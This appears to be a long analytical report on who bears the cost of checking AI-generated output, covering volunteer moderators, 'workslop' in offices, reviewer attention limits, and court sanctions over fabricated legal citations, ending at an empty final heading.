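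The moderators had trouble enforcing rules against AI content, partly because they defined it differently. One considered it perfectly acceptable for people to write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it, because the ideas are their own. Interviews like these are good evidence of what moderators worry about, but they can't measure how much time AI-generated posts take up.

Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) used private activity logs to estimate that Reddit's moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. At about $20 an hour, the typical American wage for similar work, that labor is worth $3.4 million a year. The estimate covers all moderation, including the removal of spam and abuse, so checking whether posts are accurate accounts for only part of it.

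Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. The answers looked good but were often wrong, and they arrived faster than volunteers could check them. In May 2023 the company that owns the site told moderators to stop removing answers just because they looked AI-generated, arguing that this hurt too many genuine contributors. Many moderators went on strike that June. After about two months the two sides agreed on which signs of AI use could justify removing an answer, and the ban stayed in place.

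Stack Overflow has had fewer questions to moderate since ChatGPT's release. Song and colleagues cite several studies that found a sharp drop. Programmers who ask a chatbot instead spare the volunteers some work but have to check the answer themselves, without other programmers to correct it.

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions in February 2023 after a rush of AI-written stories. Sethi points out that the closure was temporary. The magazine reopened the next month and continued to refuse AI-written work. While it was closed, honest writers could not submit stories either.

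### Who benefits from the checking

Lost trust between members of a community is harder to repair than a bug, which a maintainer can usually fix after accepting bad code. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross, a longtime editor and the organization's chief technology officer, explains that editors used to judge strangers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. AI makes this a poor guide, so editors have to check more of what strangers write.

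Moderators' unpaid work can also benefit a company. Reddit sells advertising alongside posts and licenses the posts to AI companies, and both businesses depend on volunteers keeping the posts worth reading. Wikipedia is funded by donations, but AI companies use its articles too, and *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) accuses them of exploiting a commons that others built. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wants them to pay their fair share and says several large technology companies have already signed agreements, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wales was referring to the cost of running servers, not to editors' time.

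Wikipedia's editors verify claims without pay, often obscure ones that no news organization would investigate. Professional fact-checkers also verify claims, but they select a few prominent ones and may spend hours on each. Moderators paid by a social media company mostly enforce its rules and seldom have to verify what a post says.

### The cost of deleting on suspicion

Moderators can avoid much of this work by deleting whatever looks AI-generated, but some honest writers then lose their work. Suppose 1,000 people each submit an article, and 50 of them have pasted in unchecked AI text. A detector catches 45 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 950, which is 19 articles. If a proper check takes three hours, volunteers who delete all 64 flagged articles unread save 192 hours. If the 19 honest writers spent ten hours each on their articles, they lose 190 hours, so the rule saves almost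 no labor overall.

The result depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong. If it flags only one honest writer in a thousand, about one person loses ten hours of work and the volunteers save 138 hours.

Researchers ran student Wikipedia edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch through Pangram, and it classified all of them as human. But it wrongly flagged some bibliographies and outlines in later drafts, and people who now read a lot of AI text may write more like a chatbot than students did in 2015. Detection is also harder when people use AI for specific editing tasks. *WETBench* (2025) found that the resulting text resembles human writing more closely than articles generated from a topic alone.

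Even a detector that never flagged human writing would flag some usable text. Wiki Education checked 178 flagged articles, and more than two thirds failed verification, so up to 59 did not. Deleting all 178 unread would have removed those too. Their writers could have appealed, but then someone would have had to check the articles anyway.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a compromise in which staff remove flagged text from live articles but let it return if the writer can quote a source passage supporting each claim. An honest writer with the sources at hand might need two minutes per claim, or 40 minutes for twenty claims, which is annoying but much better than losing the article. Someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer has to do the research they skipped. Requiring quotations therefore restores some of the evidence of effort that polished prose used to provide.

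The share of student work that Pangram flagged has fallen to just above 10% since Wiki Education began training and warning its participants in mid-2025. But some students may have learned to avoid detection, and the organization has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Wiki Education also works with instructors, who can make sure that students respond to its requests. A newcomer who receives the same request from a stranger may decide that contributing to Wikipedia isn't worth the trouble.

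## Paid checkers and the limits of human attention

Employers pay for the time their employees spend checking AI output, so this work does not fall on volunteers. But often one employee saves time by using AI and another has to check the result. If a company has too little time for checking, its customers may be left to find the errors.

### From the user to the customer

Sometimes only the user can check an output. In scientific programming, researchers mostly have to devise and run their own tests of AI-written code, according to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Experienced scientists compare a result with what they expect from their knowledge of the data, but newcomers have less knowledge to draw on.

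If the user doesn't check the AI's output, a colleague may have to. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, define workslop as low-effort AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. One researcher told them that a manager had put the researcher's findings into ChatGPT to produce tables and a discussion section, and the results were wrong. At another company, an engineer left with two days' notice after colleagues' AI-written code had caused scores of critical bugs.

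Senior employees often have to approve work before it leaves the organization. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington describe how an employee with no expertise in a subject can use AI to generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. They estimate that the author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed these shares. They draw on an industry panel and on organizations they spoke with but don't report a systematic set of interviews, so their account shows how the problem arises but not how common it is.

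The reversal doesn't necessarily mean more work for the reviewer. Suppose the author used to spend eight hours on a report and the reviewer two. If AI cuts the author's time to half an hour, the reviewer now does 80% of the work in the same two hours. The reviewer's load rises only if the drafts get worse or more numerous. The panel's experience suggests that both have happened, and Tate and Yang report that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

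Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI* that companies often ship AI-written code that is too long for anyone to audit. Customers then bear the risk. *AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked output to a loan that one person takes out and someone else often has to repay.

### What the workslop survey measured

The best-known figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers, conducted in August and September 2025 by BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and the Stanford Social Media Lab. About 40% had received workslop in the previous month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, as Fortune (2025) reported, while 18% of respondents had received some from people who reported to them and 16% from people above them. Each incident took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to sort out, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review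 warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*.

The researchers combined these times with respondents' reported salaries to get a figure of $186 a month. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* gives this as the cost per employee and puts the annual loss for a company of 10,000 people at $9 million. But at $186 a month for every employee, the company would lose $22 million a year. The $9 million is right only if the $186 applies to the roughly 41% of employees who receive workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $76 a month.

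Even this overstates the cost of AI, because work by a colleague who doesn't use AI also takes time to deal with. In *Stop the workslop*, Jacobs quotes a BetterUp researcher who puts the difference at about 20 minutes per incident. That is roughly a sixth of the reported time, so the extra cost to the company would be about $1.6 million a year. The estimate also leaves out any time the sender saved. If AI saves the sender an hour and adds 20 minutes of work for the recipient, the company gains 40 minutes of labor, although the recipient can reasonably resent the extra work.

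The survey answers depend on memory and on what people count as workslop. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reported that 18% of AI users admitted to sending it. The later article by Niederhoffer and colleagues put the figure at 53%, counting anyone who said at least some of the AI-generated work they sent was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem, and its chief executive co-wrote that article. The survey is decent evidence that many office workers receive workslop, but its figures for hours and dollars are rough guesses.

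It also offers some evidence on why people send work they know is poor. Respondents mainly said they were stretched too thin, and 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. Niederhoffer and colleagues therefore blame management more than individual employees. An employer that demands more output and more AI use but sets aside no time for checking in effect assigns that work to recipients.

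### Measuring the time people spend checking

Scientists who check their own AI output do the extra work but also keep the time AI saves them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Of these, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, and the 46% mentioned earlier spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saved seven hours and spent a quarter of that time checking would still gain more than five hours a week, or the full seven if the reported saving already accounts for checking.

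These percentages leave out scientists who saved no time, including any who lost the whole gain to checking. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google employees helped lead the study, and Google sells AI tools.

Computer records don't depend on memory, but they miss some checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and they did so more often when the task needed greater expertise. Some of these follow-ups must have concerned wording rather than correctness. The chats also don't show when a scientist read an answer carefully or tested it in the laboratory.

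In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed how badly people can misjudge their own time savings. It randomly decided whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) recounts that the developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had made them faster. However, in a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, developers from the first trial appeared to be about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. Many participants had declined to do some tasks without AI, so METR probably underestimated the benefit.

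Bhati cites a measurement from Google that programmers spend about 60 minutes actively working on a code change between sending it for review and getting it accepted, for example by answering reviewers' comments. The figure excludes the reviewers' time. A programmer who went from five changes a week to fifteen would spend 15 hours a week on this stage instead of five, unless each change took less time.

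Bhati also summarizes a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Autonomous coding agents raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. Bhati concludes that review, testing and the other steps before release now hold developers back. That is plausible, but the gap may also arise partly because agents split the same work into more commits, or because much of what they write isn't worth releasing. In another dataset of 6,000 sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the code the agents produced ended up in users' commits. Those users checked, or at least discarded, a lot of code before a reviewer saw any of it.

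### Oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is the amount of competent checking that the available people can do in a given time. A simple way to express it is

*C* = *n* × *h* × *d*,

where *n* is the number of people, *h* is the number of hours each can spend on checking while still competent to do it, and *d* is the share of errors they catch. Five engineers who each review for ten hours a week and catch 80% of errors provide 5 × 10 × 0.8 = 40 effective hours. If their manager asks for fifteen hours each and fatigue lowers the share to 50%, they provide 37.5. The company pays for half as many hours again and gets slightly less checking.

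A shortage should show up as longer queues, more unreviewed items, more missed errors, and more reviewers leaving. Researchers have measured some of these signs more thoroughly than others.

Queues are the easiest to count. Journal editors now wait longer to find reviewers, and curl has had a record number of confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a release. The evidence from inside companies is less direct. The gap between commits and releases is consistent with a growing queue, but that study didn't measure how long changes waited for a reviewer. Jarmak (2026) adds in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review time was already scarce in large organizations before agents began writing code, so a long queue today isn't necessarily new.

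The evidence on unreviewed items is mostly anecdotal. Murray says that unaudited code often ships, and Tate and Yang say that reviewers let documents through, but neither gives a rate. Approval records don't help much, because they look the same whether or not the approver read the document.

Missed errors are even harder to count, since an organization sees only the errors that someone catches. *Flow-by-Flow* points out how this can mislead managers. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 items, 5% of which contain an error, and catch 80% of the errors. They find 40 and miss 10. If the number of items doubles and the share of errors they catch falls to 40%, they still find 40 but miss 60. A manager who tracks only errors found would see no change.

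The best direct measurement comes from patent offices and does not involve AI. When American patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research finding that they then search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. For AI-assisted work, Bhati cites a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in which organizations that used AI more delivered software faster but less stably. Weak reviews could explain the instability, but so could the faster pace of change, even if reviews were as good as before.

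Tate and Yang report burnout and high turnover among experts, and there are a few recorded cases of individuals leaving, such as the engineer who quit over buggy code. No study in this area compares the turnover of people who review AI output with that of similar colleagues who don't.

### Rare errors and reliable machines

The share of errors people catch, *d*, depends on how often errors occur. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. The task was much simpler than reviewing a contract or a program, but a reviewer whose AI system is nearly always right also goes through long stretches without finding an error.

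People also defer to a machine that is usually correct, even when they know enough to overrule it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025). All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual references. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to receive either unaltered recommendations or ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors who did not know each participant's group scored the answers.

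The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Training evidently did not fully protect the doctors from being misled. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, it must have averaged about 62% on the flawed ones.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so some of the difference may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice. The advice was also wrong in half of the cases, far more often than in any system a hospital would buy. Doctors who noticed the first error had reason to distrust the rest of the advice, but a reviewer who sees one error in a hundred has little reason to. The effect of errors being rare would add to the effect the trial measured.

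Overloaded reviewers can therefore have both less time for each item and, if the AI is good, less reason to think that the time is well spent. Showing them what has already been checked might help them use their attention better. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* suggests that programming tools should display whether the code ran and whether anyone compared its results with known values, so that users don't have to rely on whether the output looks right.

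### The price of vigilance

An employer can try to pay people to stay alert. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argue that this costs more as AI improves.

Suppose a supervisor will check an output carefully only if doing so earns them at least $10 more on average, and the employer can't see how carefully they check. The employer can then reward care only by paying a bonus when nothing goes wrong. If the AI makes an error in one output out of ten and a careful supervisor catches every error, care raises the chance of the bonus from 90% to 100%. The bonus has to be at least $100 for that extra 10% chance to be worth $10. If the AI improves and errs in only one output out of a hundred, care raises the chance by one percentage point, so the bonus has to be at least $1,000. The employer pays this larger bonus on nearly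 every output, because nearly every output turns out fine.

Now suppose an uncaught error costs the employer $5,000. If one output in ten has an error, a careful check prevents an expected loss of $500 for a bonus of $100, so the employer pays. If one in a hundred has an error, the check prevents an expected loss of $50 but the bonus is $1,000, so the employer gives up on careful oversight. The check would still have been worth doing, since it takes only $10 of effort.

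The result depends on what the employer can observe. If the employer rewards each error that a supervisor catches, the reward must still be $1,000, but it is due only once in a hundred outputs, so it costs an average of $10 per output. That scheme needs someone to confirm that each reported error is real, and it gives the supervisor a reason to raise false alarms. The employer could also plant known errors among the real outputs, as airport security services do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. This makes errors less rare and shows which supervisors are attentive, but supervisors then spend part of their time on planted errors. Professional pride also keeps many people careful without a bonus. The argument is strongest for dull approval work, where neither pride nor any record of the supervisor's effort helps much.

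### Fewer junior jobs, fewer future experts

Oversight capacity also depends on how many people become competent at checking AI output. In Catalini's model, automation removes the routine tasks that train future checkers. "The ladder is breaking," Catalini told Murray. Tate and Yang warn that if overloaded experts resign, companies may replace them with junior staff who trust AI output more and approve it faster.

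The Decoder cites a Stanford study in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI fell by 13% from late 2022, while employment of more experienced workers in those jobs stayed flat. Murray puts the decline at around 16%, citing research that Catalini and colleagues use. The gap between age groups is consistent with AI replacing beginners' tasks and leaving judgment to more experienced workers.

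But interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies cut hiring after the pandemic, which probably hurt newcomers more than established staff. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and found that using chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. The study covered workers in general and ended before the most capable agents arrived, so it doesn't rule out harm to beginners since then.

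Neither set of figures measures expertise. A fall in junior employment would reduce the number of future reviewers only if nothing else trained them. Beginners who work with AI may get through more cases in a year and learn faster, or they may accept its answers and learn less. The worry about losing future reviewers is reasonable, but nobody can yet test it directly, because an expert reviewer can take ten years to train. Employers who cut junior posts in 2023 would not notice the missing experts until the 2030s.

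### A test inside an AI laboratory

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration in its overall progress. AI companies should be the first to escape the limits of human attention, because they have the best models, plenty of money and a strong wish to speed up their own research.

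Even a company with every advantage still depends on people for most of its changes. If the total number of changes triples and people take part in 88% of them, they take part in 264 changes for every 100 the company used to make. Their workload grows unless each change takes much less of their time.

The 88% does not measure checking, however. Someone who steers an agent may be choosing what to build or writing part of the code, and someone may review the other 12% after the agent has finished. The steady pace also doesn't prove that human attention was the limit, since computing power or the difficulty of the research could have held progress back too. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that by late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build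 its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. AI can make each person more productive even while people remain involved in most changes.

### A shortage, or a decision to check less

*Flow-by-Flow* treats the problem as a shortage that hiring can only delay. If the load on reviewers grows by 30% a year, doubling their number adds 2.6 years before the load exceeds their capacity. The growth rate is an assumption, though, and in a company the employer partly controls the load.

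Much of the evidence from companies fits a decision to employ fewer reviewers better than a shortage of people to hire. A firm short of reviewers would try to hire and keep them, but one senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang that the goal was to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. A company that makes such cuts and then has nobody with time to review its code has caused the problem itself.

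Checking less can also be the right decision. In the earlier example, a $30 check prevented $500 of harm in one output out of ten. If the AI improves until only one output in a hundred is harmful, the check prevents $5 of expected harm, and a firm that pays for all the harm it causes should stop checking. More errors may still reach customers than before. A firm that used to check 100 outputs and now releases 2,000 unchecked ones lets 20 errors through instead of none. These errors cause $10,000 of harm, but preventing them would have cost $60,000.

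A firm that pays for only a fifth of the harm will check too little. The $30 check is worth making whenever more than 6% of outputs are harmful, but this firm will make it only when more than 30% are. Outsiders might easily mistake this choice for a shortage of reviewers, because errors get through either way.

Data on pay and vacancies would help show whether competent reviewers are scarce or firms are choosing to check less. If reviewers are scarce, their pay should rise faster than that of similar workers, and their posts should stay unfilled. If firms are choosing to check less, neither should happen, and stricter liability should quickly lead them to check more. Researchers have not yet published such a comparison for people who check AI output.

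Some limits don't depend on what an employer decides. Language-processing conferences have had to assign papers to reviewers from other specialties, and training a specialist takes more than a few months, whatever the budget. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. For example, a predicted protein function has to pass a test in a living system, and while more laboratories might shorten the wait for that test, more attentive reviewers would not.

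## Courts that charge the cost of checking to the filer

A court can order someone who files unchecked AI output to pay the people who had to check it. A journal can reject or ban an author who cites invented papers, but it can't make the author pay the reviewers for their time.

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, summarizes it. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made the lawyers write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake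 opinion. The fine went to the court, so the airline's lawyers got nothing for the time they had spent looking for the decisions.

By 23 November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database misses fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. In 2025 Charlotin told NPR that there were probably "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). The database also covers the United States better than other countries because American court records are easier to search. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

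### Who checks a legal citation

The lawyer who signs a filing must check it. By signing, the lawyer certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims. An appeals court held in 2024 that the rule requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the cases they cite.

If the lawyer filing a brief doesn't check its citations, the work passes to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?*. Opposing counsel usually look first because they have to answer the argument. In one New York appeal, the plaintiff's lawyer noticed that six cases in the opening brief did not exist, and the appeal papers turned out to contain 23 fake citations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. Sometimes the judge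 has to find the fakes. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes a New York magistrate judge who found five invented cases in one motion and then had to research how other courts punish fake citations, instead of settling a routine procedural question.

An invented case can take longer to check than a real one, because a checker who finds nothing has to try other spellings and databases before accusing a lawyer of citing a fake.

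### Awards that repay the checker

In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. A lawyer who uncovers fake citations therefore needs an exception to recover the cost. Rule 11 provides one, but only if the lawyer files a motion for sanctions after giving the other side 21 days to withdraw the faulty filing. Without such a motion, a judge can use the rule to impose a penalty but not to award fees to the opponent. Judges can also award fees when a lawyer has acted in bad faith or, under a federal statute, has prolonged a case "unreasonably and vexatiously".

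Joel MacMull, a lawyer in a trademark case, used these last two routes, according to Judge Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026). In June 2025 Steven Feldman filed a brief for one of the defendants. MacMull, who represented another defendant, found that it cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman quoted. He emailed Feldman a list of the errors. Feldman asked him to "run" a new draft, which MacMull and the judge both understood as a request to check its citations. MacMull refused and told the court.

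Feldman later filed two more documents with false citations. He said under oath that he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review but had not fully checked the citations himself. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered judgment against his client and allowed MacMull to apply for fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that, in what is evidently the same case, the judge ordered the lawyer in October 2026 to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered the false citations, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

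The brief cited 60 cases. At three minutes each, Feldman could have confirmed that they existed in three hours, which would cost $1,500 at an assumed rate of $500 an hour. Reading each for half an hour would have cost $15,000, well below the $39,000 award. The comparison is rough because the award probably also covers letters to the court, a hearing and collecting the money. But the comparison leaves out the time of the judge and clerks, and the loss to the client, which could no longer defend itself against the claims.

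Other judges have made similar awards. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of opposing counsel's costs. The lawyer had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, Bloomberg Law reported.

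When a court orders a filer to pay for the checking of its citations, the award reimburses only a check that found a problem. Suppose one brief in fifty contains an invented case and looking up a brief's citations takes three hours. Lawyers who check every brief then spend 150 hours for each brief with an invented case, and the award covers three of them. Clients whose opponents did nothing wrong pay for the other 147. The extra work is smaller if the lawyers would have read most of the cited cases anyway.

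### Fines that leave the checker unpaid

The money from many sanctions goes to someone who did none of the checking. Loudon (2026) reports that a New York appeals court ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay $10,500 to a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers. In Pennsylvania, a federal judge directed a $4,000 fine to a nonprofit legal service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

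In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from September 2025, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated (WisBlawg, 2025). The court fined the lawyer $10,000, payable to its clerk, partly because the judges had spent "excessive time" checking authorities that did not exist, according to CLM. It awarded nothing to opposing counsel, who had neither detected the fabrications nor reported them. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggests this may be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to do both. Refusing compensation makes sense, since there was no checking to repay. But it also gives lawyers a reason to check every opposing brief, in addition to the checking that Rule 11 requires of the filer.

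In March 2026, a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each and also ordered them to pay their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal and double costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). Their briefs contained more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, but the court did not expressly find that AI had produced them.

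### The cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability for an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. For errors in legal citations, that person is usually the lawyer who files them, just as authors can usually check their own references with the least work.

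In a Delaware case, a judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, paid nothing even though he accepted responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. He had received the filing at the last minute, so he presumably had the least chance to check it.

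Some filers may still skip checking if they only have to repay the person who catches their errors, because some errors escape notice. Suppose a check costs $1,500, one unchecked brief in ten contains a fake, and each fake costs other people $20,000. The expected harm from not checking is $2,000, so the lawyer should check. But if others trace only half of the fakes, a lawyer who has to repay the harm expects to pay $1,000 and saves $500 by not checking. A $20,000 fine on top of the compensation raises the expected payment back to $2,000. The fee award pays the person who did the checking, and the fine makes up for the errors that nobody traced. Lawyers also risk their reputation and their license, so the fine may not have to be that large.

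### Filers who cannot pay

The principle works less well for people without lawyers, who account for most of the cases. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and many can't afford the commercial databases that lawyers use. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where a tribunal could expect people to run "a simple search" on a free national database. American filers can look up citations for free on the nonprofit Free Law Project's website, CourtListener, but its collection is incomplete, so a case missing from it may still be real.

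A fee award against someone who has no money leaves the cost of checking with the opponent. Judges in New York's state courts have not been imposing large fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). This leniency is humane, and it probably does little to weaken deterrence among people who have never heard of the penalties. It also means courts return the cost to the filer mainly when a lawyer made the mistake, which is a minority of cases. A court could prevent more errors by giving people a citation checker when they file.

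### When both sides are at fault, or the case is real

In June 2026 a judge in Mississippi removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI in their arguments (Amir 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). When both sides cite invented cases, neither has much claim to compensation and the court has to do the checking, so a fine paid to the court fits better than a fee award. Removing the lawyers also punishes them, but their clients then have to find new lawyers and may have to pay them to start again.

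Misdescriptions of real cases are harder to catch than invented ones. A citation database can confirm that a case exists, but someone has to read the case to tell that it does not support the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

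The filer can still avoid misdescribing a real case more easily than anyone else, since a lawyer who has read the case knows roughly what it says. But a misdescription is harder to punish than an invented case, because the judge has to decide whether it is false or only an ambitious reading of the kind lawyers are supposed to argue for their clients.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the number of cases

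For a long time, penalties and the number of cases rose together. In April 2025 a judge put the usual penalty at $1,500 to $5,000, and by that December a court in Oregon had fined one lawyer $15,500. The database grew from 206 cases in July 2025 to 712 in late December. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

Case numbers seem to have started falling since then. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, not sanctions.

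The decline may be smaller than it looks. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years, but the database listed 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, as these totals suggest, Charlotin found about 230 of the older decisions after 2025 ended. The third quarter would need only 86 late additions to match the first quarter's current figure, although the first quarter may grow too. Decisions also lag behind filings, and Judge Failla ruled more than seven months after Feldman's first brief.

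If sanctions were the main cause, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than those involving people without lawyers, who face smaller penalties. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives a count from April 2026 in which lawyers accounted for 509 of 1,345 incidents, or 38%. If that count came from Charlotin's database, as its size suggests, the later total of "more than 800" cases involving lawyers implies that they accounted for between 29% and 39% of the cases added since then. Their share may therefore have fallen clearly or not at all.

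The evidence that models have improved is also mixed. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document. But the newest models tested were from late 2025, before the decline in court cases, so the results can't rule out Charlotin's explanation.

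A fall in invented cases may also mean that other kinds of error are replacing them. The Fifth Circuit observed that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Fewer people catch these errors, so fewer reach the database.

### Could AI companies be made to pay?

AI companies can prevent some of these errors more cheaply than anyone else, because one improvement protects every user. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being false, independently of the others, about half of documents with ten citations contain at least one false citation. If the chance is 1.23%, about one in nine does. A company can also connect its chatbot to a database of real cases.

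In every award described here, the filer or the filer's firm paid, not the company behind the AI tool. The usual view blames the lawyer. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), the AI invents the case but "the lawyer perfects the violation by filing it". The company doesn't know which answers will end up in court, while a lawyer can check a particular brief in a few hours.

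Current law makes it hard to charge the company that supplies the AI tool. The opponent who checks the filing has no contract with the company, and American negligence law generally does not compensate strangers for purely financial losses. Product liability law mostly covers injuries and damaged property. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but does not cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of looking up citations. A lawyer who used the tool has a contract with the company, but it usually includes an instruction to check the output and a limit on what the company owes.

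A customer may have a better claim if the seller promised too much. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites tests in which commercial legal research tools, some marketed as free of hallucinations, gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries. Even then, the seller could reply that a lawyer has a duty to read the cases.

The case for charging the AI company is stronger when the filer has no lawyer and no money, because the company can pay and can prevent the error. However, the company might respond by refusing to answer legal questions, which would hurt the same people. Making companies liable only for invented citations, and exempting those that check citations against a database, would reduce that risk, but courts and opposing parties would still have to catch subtler errors.

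### Naming the checker in advance

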